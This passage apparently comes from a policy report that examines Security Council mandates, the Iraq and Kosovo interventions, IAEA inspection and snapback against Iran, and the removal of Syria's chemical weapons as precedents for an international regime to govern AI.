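The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February 1991, with Kuwait free and Saddam Hussein still in power. Polls before the war had shown that Americans strongly wanted him gone. President George Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. The mandate was not the only restraint, since he also feared the burden of an occupation and a power vacuum in the region. Arab governments had refused to fight to overthrow Saddam, and a march on Baghdad would probably have split the coalition.

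### The same coalition until 2003

| Date | Resolution | What the Council did | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | 660 | Condemned the invasion | 14–0–0 (Yemen not voting) |
| 6 August 1990 | 661 | Imposed a trade embargo | 13–0–2 |
| 29 November 1990 | 678 | Authorised force | 12–2–1 |
| 3 April 1991 | 687 | Set ceasefire terms and created inspections | 12–1–2 |
| 17 December 1999 | 1284 | Replaced the inspectorate | 11–0–4 |
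| 8 November 2002 | 1441 | Gave Iraq a final chance to disarm | 15–0–0 |

Resolution 687 changed the coalition's task from expelling Iraq's army from Kuwait to disarming Iraq. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, accept its border with Kuwait, pay compensation and return prisoners. A new UN Special Commission inspected the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear ones. The embargo stayed in force to make Iraq cooperate. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had also made biological ones.

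By then Council members disagreed about what would end the embargo. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, Iraq could export oil again once it had disarmed. But in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament would be enough. This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, and France and Russia could fairly complain that the United States had changed the terms.

Enforcement then gradually weakened. France stopped patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq at the end of 1996. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and the following month newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. Iraq sold oil outside UN controls through Jordan, Turkey and Syria, and by 2000 foreign aircraft were landing in Baghdad again. When the Council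 set up a new inspectorate in 1999, China, France and Russia abstained.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the United States far less willing to tolerate an Iraq that might have such weapons, but changed other governments' views of Iraq much less. The simple model of a triggering event leaves out uneven shocks of this kind.

All fifteen members of the Security Council, including Syria, voted for Resolution 1441 in November 2002. They found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences", but they had not agreed who would decide that the opportunity had passed. France, Russia and China declared that the resolution did not make the use of force automatic, while the United States said it did not need another vote. The inspectors returned and reported that Iraq was cooperating in part and that they had found no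 stockpiles. Britain, Spain and the United States drafted a further resolution, but France threatened to veto it and they could not find the nine votes it needed. They dropped it on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later.

Britain's legal case for the 2003 Iraq war rested on an authorisation from 1990. The Council had authorised force to uphold Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace in the area, and had set no expiry date. The British government argued that the ceasefire had only suspended this authority and that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms revived it. Most international lawyers rejected this. But Britain could make the argument only because the Council had written an open-ended mandate when it was nearly united, and some members later found that they could not withdraw it because any permanent member could veto its repeal.

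Unity after the invasion of Kuwait lasted through the end of the war, seven months later. Members enforced the embargo together for perhaps another five or six years, with growing complaints. On paper, their agreement lasted twelve years. This may reflect the fading attention that Downs described, but three other explanations also fit much of the record.

The embargo hurt the economies of Iraq's neighbours and caused suffering among ordinary Iraqis, which turned publics in Europe and the Arab world against it. Such harms build up over time, so their effect is hard to distinguish from that of fading interest. Commercial motives also played a part. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars from the Soviet period, and Russian and French oil companies had signed or were negotiating contracts that depended on the embargo's end. These motives help explain weakening support for the embargo in the 1990s,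 but not why Germany, Canada, Mexico and Chile also refused to support war in 2003, when they had far less money at stake and a good deal to lose by annoying Washington.

Doubt about the evidence explains the final split better. Everyone could see the Iraqi army in Kuwait in 1990, but the case for war in 2003 rested on weapons that inspectors had not found before the invasion and American searchers did not find after it. Thompson cites a January 2003 poll in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Doubt was probably not the only reason, since some governments disliked the idea of overthrowing another government by force, whatever it was hiding. The 1990 coalition had united over Kuwait and had never agreed to overthrow the Iraqi government, and its unity did not extend to that new aim.

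### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. In 1998 Yugoslav forces fighting an Albanian insurgency killed civilians and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Security Council declared the situation a threat to peace that September, but Russia made clear that it would veto any authorisation of force. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without asking for a vote, and continued for 78 days.

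Two days into the campaign, Russia put a draft resolution to the Council that called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanded that it stop. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and twelve members voted against. NATO's supporters have emphasised this result. Five of the twelve were NATO members voting on their own conduct, but the other seven, including Argentina, Brazil and Malaysia, had no such stake. Still, a refusal to condemn falls far short of the prior authorisation that Article 53 of the Charter requires for regional enforcement. The three NATO members with vetoes could also have defeated the draft even if it had won a majority.

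In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, initiated by Sweden's prime minister, published *The Kosovo Report*, which concluded that NATO's intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but RFE/RL reported at the time that the commission considered it legitimate because NATO had exhausted the diplomatic avenues. The commission admitted that threatening to bomb Yugoslavia during the negotiations also violated the UN Charter. But it found no reason to think that better diplomacy would have worked, since the minimum terms acceptable to Belgrade and to the Kosovo Albanians were incompatible. It held that Russia's fixed intention to veto any enforcement was the main reason NATO had to act without a mandate.

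If a permanent member will block action whatever the facts, its veto is arguably no longer evidence about whether action is justified, and so loses its moral force, though not its legal force. But any alliance facing a veto can call it unreasonable. Over Kosovo, NATO decided by itself that there was an emergency, that diplomacy had failed and that Russia's veto was unreasonable. Another alliance could make the same three judgements in a case where they were false. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo's separation from Serbia as a precedent.

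The commissioners saw the danger. They wrote that the law on such interventions urgently needed clarification, and that Kosovo taught "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" rather than opening a new era. Their verdict is easier to accept as an excuse for one case than as a rule for later ones, because an excuse leaves the law unchanged and the next alliance still has to justify its own intervention. Even as an excuse, it rests heavily on the results, which were mixed. Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo during the bombing, although most returned within weeks of its end.

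On 10 June 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with Russia in favour and China abstaining. The resolution put Kosovo under a UN civil administration and authorised an international force, led by NATO, to keep order. The Council had not authorised the military campaign that preceded the resolution, unlike the campaign in Kuwait, which it authorised but did not manage.

### Why strong states ask for a mandate

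The United States spent months bargaining for votes even though it had the military power to act alone in all three cases, and in Kuwait its partners may have slowed it down.

Thompson argues that a mandate conveys information because it is hard to obtain. Other governments know that a powerful state might be planning more than it admits. A state with wide ambitions would not accept limits on its aims, long delays and scrutiny from critical members, so a state that does accept them shows that its aims are limited. A mandate also informs foreign publics, who know little about the conflict and have little reason to study it. Approval from a body with varied members gives them a quick way to judge whether the action will serve anyone besides the state proposing it.

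Thompson borrows this idea from research on committees in the US Congress. A committee's recommendation tells the rest of the legislature more when its members usually disagree than when they all want the same outcome. An ad hoc coalition resembles a committee of like-minded members because only states that already favour the action join, and NATO's approval has something of the same weakness. In 1990 the Security Council included Cuba, Ethiopia, Finland, Malaysia and Yemen alongside its permanent members, which is part of why its vote impressed people.

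Some of the evidence from Kuwait fits this argument well. Gorbachev told Baker in November 1990 that the Soviets had noticed he was "not losing [his] cool", and the French president, François Mitterrand, said that self-defence under Article 51 was sound law but would not persuade 55 million French people who were not lawyers. But the side payments weaken the argument. If some members sold their votes, those votes are weaker evidence of whether the war was a good idea, and a foreign public that knew of the deals would have reason to discount them.

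Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, argues instead that governments look to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of a war. Suppose ten governments would all suffer if the leading power began using force wherever it liked. Together they could punish it by closing bases, refusing to help with reconstruction or withholding cooperation elsewhere, but one that tried this alone would only damage its own relations with Washington. Each therefore wants to know above all whether the others will treat a particular war as going too far. A Council vote gives them all a public answer at once. It works as a focal point, a result that people settle on because each expects the others to. This explanation does not depend on Council members having special wisdom about right and wrong.

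Events in 2003 partly support Voeten. Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops invade from its territory, and the United States struggled to find peacekeepers and money afterwards. But no states organised serious resistance to the war, and two months after the invasion the Council voted 14–0 to lift the trade embargo and recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers. Acting without a mandate made the invasion and occupation harder for the United States, but not enough to deter it.

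The two explanations differ on whether a new body could do the Council's work. If Thompson is right, any organisation with sufficiently varied and representative members could do it once it had a record of refusing authorisation. If Voeten is right, governments would first have to come to expect one another to follow the new body's votes. That might take decades, and it would be better to start before a crisis.

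Hurd's account, in which states defer to the Council because they believe it has the right to rule, competes with both. Thompson tests it by reading 325 pages of Council speeches from 1990, and finds only one approving use of "legitimacy" or "legitimate" to describe the Council or its resolutions. This is weaker evidence against Hurd's account than it looks, because the same speakers often called the resolutions the "will" of the international community. Thompson counts that phrase as a reference to the Council's varied membership, but it sounds just as much like a claim to rightful authority. He allows that publics probably respond to both.

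### What approval does to public support

Polling suggests that a Security Council mandate can increase a leader's support at home. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, examined how the American president's popularity changed in every militarised interstate dispute involving the United States from 1945 to 2001. When the Council supported the American side, approval of the president rose by up to nine percentage points more than it otherwise would have. Support from other international bodies had no such effect.

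Experts also respond to multilateral backing. In *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) presented American foreign policy professionals with hypothetical interventions, telling some that the action had multilateral backing and others that the United States would act alone. Average support was 15 points higher with backing, according to a summary of the research from Oxford University Press (2019). These professionals presumably did not need foreign diplomats to help them judge whether a war was wise, so they may have cared more that partners would share the burden.

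The largest figures come from outside the United States. Thompson reports Gallup International polls from January 2003 in which the prospect of UN authorisation raised support for war in Iraq by between 30 and 50 per cent in most European Union countries, by 46 per cent in Canada and by 56 per cent in Australia. The question was hypothetical, so these numbers may overstate the effect of a real vote. Thompson also notes that roughly 70 per cent of western Europeans supported intervention in 1990, compared with 19 per cent of Europeans in early 2003. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the mandate, because Iraq had just invaded a neighbour in 1990 but not in 2003.

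There is less agreement on why approval has this effect. LSE's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015) describes an experiment in which UN authorisation made military action seem more politically legitimate to Japanese respondents. It did not make the action seem more legal to them, or change their expectations of its cost, length or outcome. Those expectations should have changed if respondents used a mandate as a short cut to judging consequences. The result fits Hurd's account better than Thompson's, at least for the Japanese public.

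A government can win support at home for a war without a mandate. American support for the 2003 Iraq war was high among both Republicans and Democrats, even though France and Russia had threatened vetoes (Gershkoff and Kushner, 2005). Gershkoff and Kushner connect this support to how President George W. Bush regularly mentioned Iraq and the attacks of 11 September together. When the public is frightened, it follows its own leaders, and the Council's decision matters mainly abroad.

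People abroad may also approve of using force without wanting their own country to take part. In the autumn of 1990, 75 per cent of French respondents approved of using force against Iraq, but only 42 per cent wanted France to take part. Three-fifths of Italians favoured force, but only a third favoured sending Italian combat troops. A mandate made it politically possible for governments to help, but many of their voters would still have preferred to leave the fighting to others.

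### From war to rules on technology

These cases are most relevant to an AI regime where one state, probably the United States, would lead the enforcement. Many governments would see a ban on chip sales to a country that refused inspection as a way of protecting American companies. The reassurance that Thompson describes would then matter even more than it did in 1990, when the United States was not competing commercially with Kuwait's neighbours. To provide it, the leading state would have to accept limits on its own conduct, such as inspection of its developers on the same terms.

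The cases are much less help with enforcing rules against a great power. Iraq and Yugoslavia were weak countries without allies, and no coalition has ever used force under a Council mandate against a permanent member. Thompson limits his argument to strong states coercing others by military means, and suggests, but does not test, that it should extend to economic pressure. Three wars led by the same country, two of them against the same opponent, are also a small sample for drawing general rules.

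Compliance with a rule on technology is harder to observe than the outcome of a war, and enforcing it takes longer. A coalition could tell when Iraq had left Kuwait, but it could never be sure that Iraq had no hidden weapons. A government that suspected a forbidden training run would face the same kind of uncertainty. A war ends, but a regime on AI would need inspectors, budgets and agreed judgements about compliance for as long as anyone could build the systems it covered. The disarmament of Iraq after 1991 is therefore a closer precedent than the war over Kuwait. The inspectors did most of what the Council had asked of them, but the coalition broke up, partly because its members did not believe one another about the results.

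## Nuclear inspection and the Iranian case

The inspectors who disarmed Iraq in the 1990s worked under orders that the Security Council had written for one defeated country. Elsewhere, nuclear inspectors need the agreement of the state they inspect. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can report a violation but can do little to punish it, and so leaves enforcement to the Council. Anyone who calls for an "IAEA for AI" is in effect asking for this division between inspection and enforcement. Governments settled on it after failing to agree on a single body to do both jobs.

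### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling atomic energy to a new UN commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The idea came from a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The committee's advisers had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors and material for bombs. If an international body ran the plants, a state that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant openly.

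Baruch added penalties to the committee's scheme. A state that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors early on, while the United States kept its monopoly until the last stage. Western states and their friends had a majority in most UN bodies, so Soviet leaders saw an authority without a veto as an American one. Soviet scientists were also secretly working on a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The commission endorsed the American approach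 in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the American plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake. In his view, punishing a great power would mean war whatever the vote, and other states could fight that war without a treaty promising it, so the clause gave them nothing and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. He was probably right that the clause gave them nothing, but Stalin might well have rejected foreign ownership of his nuclear plants even if he could have vetoed the penalties.

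### From a safeguards agreement to the Security Council

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, which would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not divert it to weapons. This became the IAEA, whose statute came into force in 1957. The Soviet Union could accept it because the agency could not take over national plants or inspect a country without that country's consent.

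The duty to accept inspection comes mostly from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which has no inspectors of its own. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A state without nuclear weapons joins the NPT. Article III obliges it to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all its nuclear material.
2. It signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its material. Inspectors check the declarations by visiting sites, taking samples and reading seals and cameras.
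3. The inspectors report through the IAEA's director general to its Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. The Board decides by majority, and no member has a veto.
4. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to put things right. Under Article XII.C of the statute it also reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
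5. The Security Council decides what to do under its own powers, with the usual vetoes.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Board can therefore report a state that shuts inspectors out without proof that it is building a bomb. The Board's own penalties matter little to a country that can make its own fuel. It can suspend technical help, ask for the return of material and equipment that the IAEA or its members supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights.

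The IAEA's inspectors and director general make the technical judgements, but its Board is political, like the Security Council, because its members are governments. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article on the procedure, points out that under the statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance, yet in practice the Board has wide discretion over what counts as reportable and when to report it.

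### Iran, 2002 to 2018

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that splits easily, to around 4 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. For years inspectors had visited only the sites Iran had declared. After the announcement, they established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for about eighteen years.

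The disclosure was a much less dramatic trigger than the invasion of Kuwait. It harmed nobody, and governments disagreed about what it showed. The United States wanted to refer Iran to the Security Council at once, while Britain, France and Germany (the E3) preferred to negotiate. Iran suspended enrichment for a time and allowed wider inspections. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, after the talks had broken down, and reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral.

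In July 2006 the Council went beyond enforcing existing rules and ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which the NPT doesn't prohibit under safeguards. Iran refused, and that December, in Resolution 1737, the Council banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology, froze assets and set up a committee to oversee the measures. Later resolutions extended the penalties to arms and banking, and in 2010 the Council added a panel of experts to investigate violations.

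The early results were poor. Iran reacted to the referral by withdrawing the wider access it had given inspectors, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The most painful economic measures came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for that oil. The UN resolutions helped the EU and the United States justify these measures, but it is hard to say how much less they would have done without the resolutions.

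In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the E3, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stockpile and accept unusually close inspection in return for relief from economic sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 by fifteen votes to none (UN Security Council, 2015).

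The resolution gave the inspectors an unusual role, since the earlier UN penalties would end when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken specified steps. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and, according to a UN report reproduced by Iran Watch, seven earlier resolutions lapsed the same day. The Council did not have to vote again because it had agreed to this in advance.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them. It later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

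### How snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that Iran might cheat, and that Russia or China might then veto any attempt to bring the penalties back. Their solution, known as snapback, was to have the Council vote on continuing the relief instead of restoring the penalties. As *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council did not pass a resolution to continue the relief within thirty days, all the old penalties came back automatically.

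Snapback let any one permanent member restore the penalties by vetoing continued relief, whereas under the ordinary procedure one member could have vetoed their return. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". It came close to what Baruch had wanted, though only for one country and one set of penalties, and this time Moscow voted for it. The risk fell on Iran rather than Russia, and it was to last only until 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

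The text left room for argument about who could use the procedure. In August 2020 the United States tried to use it, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Nearly every other member of the Council, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and the attempt failed.

### The strikes and snapback in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence, while the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the attacks illegal. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and refused to let inspectors into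 the bombed sites.

The E3 had only a few months left to use snapback. *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes how the E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Council, citing a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume inspections, but it contained no dates, and the E3 went ahead with snapback.

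On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. Neither draft came near the nine votes required, so Britain, France and the United States did not need to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

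Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). In a joint letter, Russia, China and Iran had already called the E3's notification "null and void". They argued that the E3 had sided with the United States after the US left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran and had not followed the deal's dispute procedure. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) stressed the last point, because the procedure allowed 35 days for a settlement before anyone could go to the Council.

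According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. This reading fits the words of the resolution better. The complaint about procedure is also weaker than it sounds because, as Sievers and Daws describe, the E3 had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and its time limit had then been extended with no new deadline. The complaint about the E3's own conduct is harder to dismiss, because a state that has abandoned an agreement can't usually claim rights under it. But the E3, unlike the United States, had never left the agreement. No court has ruled on these questions.

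### Inspection and enforcement since

The UN Secretariat and most Council members treated the penalties as restored. Russia and China did not, and argued that the Council's involvement with the Iranian nuclear question had ended on 18 October 2025. Voeten argues that a Council decision is useful because every government can see it and expects the others to act on it. Governments now had two incompatible versions of what the Council had decided, each backed by permanent members.

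Snapback had removed the veto from one vote, but the committee that oversees the penalties works by consensus, so Russia and China could block nearly everything it did. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says that the committee held no meetings and had no chair in its first nine months. It received thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and let them through, though each time Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee. They also blocked a proposed update to the list of penalised people and companies, the appointment of eight experts and the committee's own report. Other Council members could still discuss the subject, because the veto does not apply to votes on procedure. In June 2026 the Council voted 11–2 to hold a meeting about a report that had not been produced. At that meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned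 Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily take over the reporting.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that Britain insisted the sanctions still bound every UN member, and accused Russia of helping Iran evade them and of taking Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. A government that trades with Iran in breach of the sanctions now has little reason to fear a UN investigation. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that several states set up after Russia ended the monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

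Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to return, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September the inspectors visited the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, but not the bombed sites.

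The IAEA estimates that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. It believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. Inspectors have never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told them about shortly before the first attack.

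On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the non-compliance it had found fifteen months earlier. The penalties a referral might have led to had already been restored, at least on paper, and Russia and China could veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

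By November the two sides were deadlocked over inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted, according to *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026). At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

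| Date | Body and decision | For–against–abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | IAEA Board reports Iran to the Council | 27–3–5 | For |
| December 2006 | Council imposes first penalties | 15–0–0 | For |
| June 2010 | Council widens penalties and creates expert panel | 12–2–1 | For |
| July 2015 | Council endorses the deal and snapback | 15–0–0 | For |
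| June 2025 | IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Against |
| September 2025 | Council rejects continued relief | 4–9–2 | For relief |
| September 2026 | IAEA Board reports Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | Against |
| September 2026 | Council fails to renew expert panel | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |

Russia and China were part of the enforcing coalition for about a decade. They left it because the United States broke a deal that both had backed, and because Russia needed Iranian weapons after 2022. It is impossible to tell from the votes which mattered more.

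### What the division gained and lost

The clearest gain was wide membership. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and nearly all of those without nuclear weapons have accepted inspection. Governments can accept inspectors more easily if a bad report leads only to a debate in another body, where they may have allies. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that fewer states would have joined if the IAEA had been able to punish them, though nobody can prove it.

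The division also helped the inspectors' credibility. Because the IAEA does not choose the penalties, it has less reason to adjust its findings to suit them. In 2018 it kept reporting that Iran was within the limits, although the American government would have preferred a different finding. In 2025 the Russian and Chinese case against snapback was mostly about law, procedure and American conduct, and hardly addressed the IAEA's measurements of the stockpile. Iran accuses the IAEA of political reporting, but it relied on the agency's reports while they were favourable. The inspectors are also credible partly because they can weigh uranium and measure how far it is enriched. An inspectorate for AI would have to judge how dangerous a model is, and governments could dispute that judgement more easily.

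The division between the two bodies delayed enforcement. More than four years passed between the disclosure of Natanz and the first UN penalties. In the second round the Board put off its referral three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. The division explains only part of the delay. Governments on the Board held back partly because they hoped for a negotiated settlement, and they might have done the same on a board that could impose penalties itself.

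Enforcement was also selective, and a state's chances of being punished have depended at least as much on its allies as on what inspectors found. The Board has reported six states to the Council. Iraq was already under Council control, and Romania and Libya had confessed. North Korea, reported in 1993, faced no UN sanctions until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test. Syria, reported in 2011 over a secret reactor, faced none because Russia and China opposed them. South Korea admitted in 2004 to undeclared enrichment experiments, but the Board did not report it. The NPT does not require inspections of the five nuclear powers it recognises, and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty.

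Defenders of the arrangement reply, with some justification, that inspectors would achieve nothing without the Council's backing. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, after a four-year absence, when the Council was debating its case and an American army was gathering nearby. The thirty-day countdown of 2025 seems to have helped bring about Iran's September agreement with the IAEA. Between 2016 and 2018, when relief from UN sanctions depended on their reports, inspectors had better access in Iran than at any time before or since.

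But Iran responded to the referral in 2006 by reducing inspectors' access, and in the autumn of 2025 it abandoned its new agreement with the IAEA after the penalties returned. The Council's backing helped inspectors most when Iran could avoid or remove penalties by letting them in. It no longer can, because lifting the restored penalties would take a Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran's main condition for readmitting inspectors is now an end to the American military threat, which neither the IAEA nor the Council can provide.

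## Removing Syria's chemical weapons

Governments acted much faster over Syria's chemical weapons than over Iran's enrichment plant. Thirty-seven days after a chemical attack in 2013, they issued a binding order for Syria to disarm, and the chemicals that Syria declared had left the country within a year. The United States and Russia arranged this even though they supported opposite sides in Syria's civil war.

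### From the attack to the order

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and now prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. But Britain's parliament voted against taking part, Russia would have vetoed a UN Security Council mandate, and Congress looked unlikely to approve. On 9 September Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day.

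Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, negotiated in Geneva for three days and on 14 September announced a framework for destroying the whole arsenal by mid-2014. The deal would save Russia's ally from bombing and give the United States a way to eliminate weapons that air strikes could not safely destroy. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using such weapons, the same day.

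The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with it. All the parties meet in its Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors. Like the IAEA's Board, the Executive Council can refer grave cases to the UN Security Council.

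On 27 September the Executive Council adopted a timetable for Syria, and a few hours later the Security Council made it binding by unanimously adopting *Resolution 2118 (2013)*. Inspections had to start by 1 October, and Syria had to let inspectors into "any and all sites". It had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. Pakistan's delegate hoped that the Council's "new found unity" would last, according to the Pakistan Mission to the UN.

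The Security Council's unity depended on leaving open who had carried out the Ghouta attack. UN investigators had confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had used it. Western governments blamed the Syrian army and Russia blamed the rebels. The Council therefore condemned the attack without naming an attacker, and promised measures under Chapter VII after any use of chemical weapons "by anyone" in Syria.

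It did not say what those measures would be, and accounts of the Geneva deal already differed. *US, Russia reach agreement on Syria weapons* (Heilprin and Lee, 2013) described penalties short of military action, while RFE/RL reported Kerry as saying that a resolution could authorise force. The Council would have to vote again before it could impose anything, and Russia could veto the result. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) included a comment that the threat of strikes had changed Bashar al-Assad's calculations, and that any strikes for non-compliance would now have the Council's backing. The comment was probably right about Assad's calculations but turned out to be wrong about the Council's backing.

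### Who removed the weapons

When the framework appeared, it was unclear who would run the operation. The Trench's annotated commentary, *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, asked whether the Security Council would set up its own commission, as it had for Iraq, and borrow inspectors from the OPCW. The Council left the OPCW in charge. In the Council's record of the meeting (2013), Lavrov stressed that the OPCW would have the leading role and the UN would assist. From October 2013 to September 2014 the two organisations ran a joint mission, in which the OPCW inspected and the UN handled security, transport and relations with the warring parties.

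Neither organisation owned a suitable ship or a destruction plant, so states had to supply them. But the convention forbids its parties to acquire or transfer chemical weapons, and Denmark would have done both by carrying Syrian mustard agent on a Danish ship. In paragraph 10 of Resolution 2118, the Council authorised UN members to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" the weapons. Under Article 103 of the Charter, that authority prevailed over the convention's ban. The states doing the work therefore needed the Council's approval to stay within the law.

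Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2013 the OPCW's director-general had estimated the arsenal at about 1,000 tonnes, as bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, noted, so the total gave no hint that Syria was holding anything back. The removal went as follows:

- By the end of October 2013 Syria had disabled its declared production equipment, just before the deadline.
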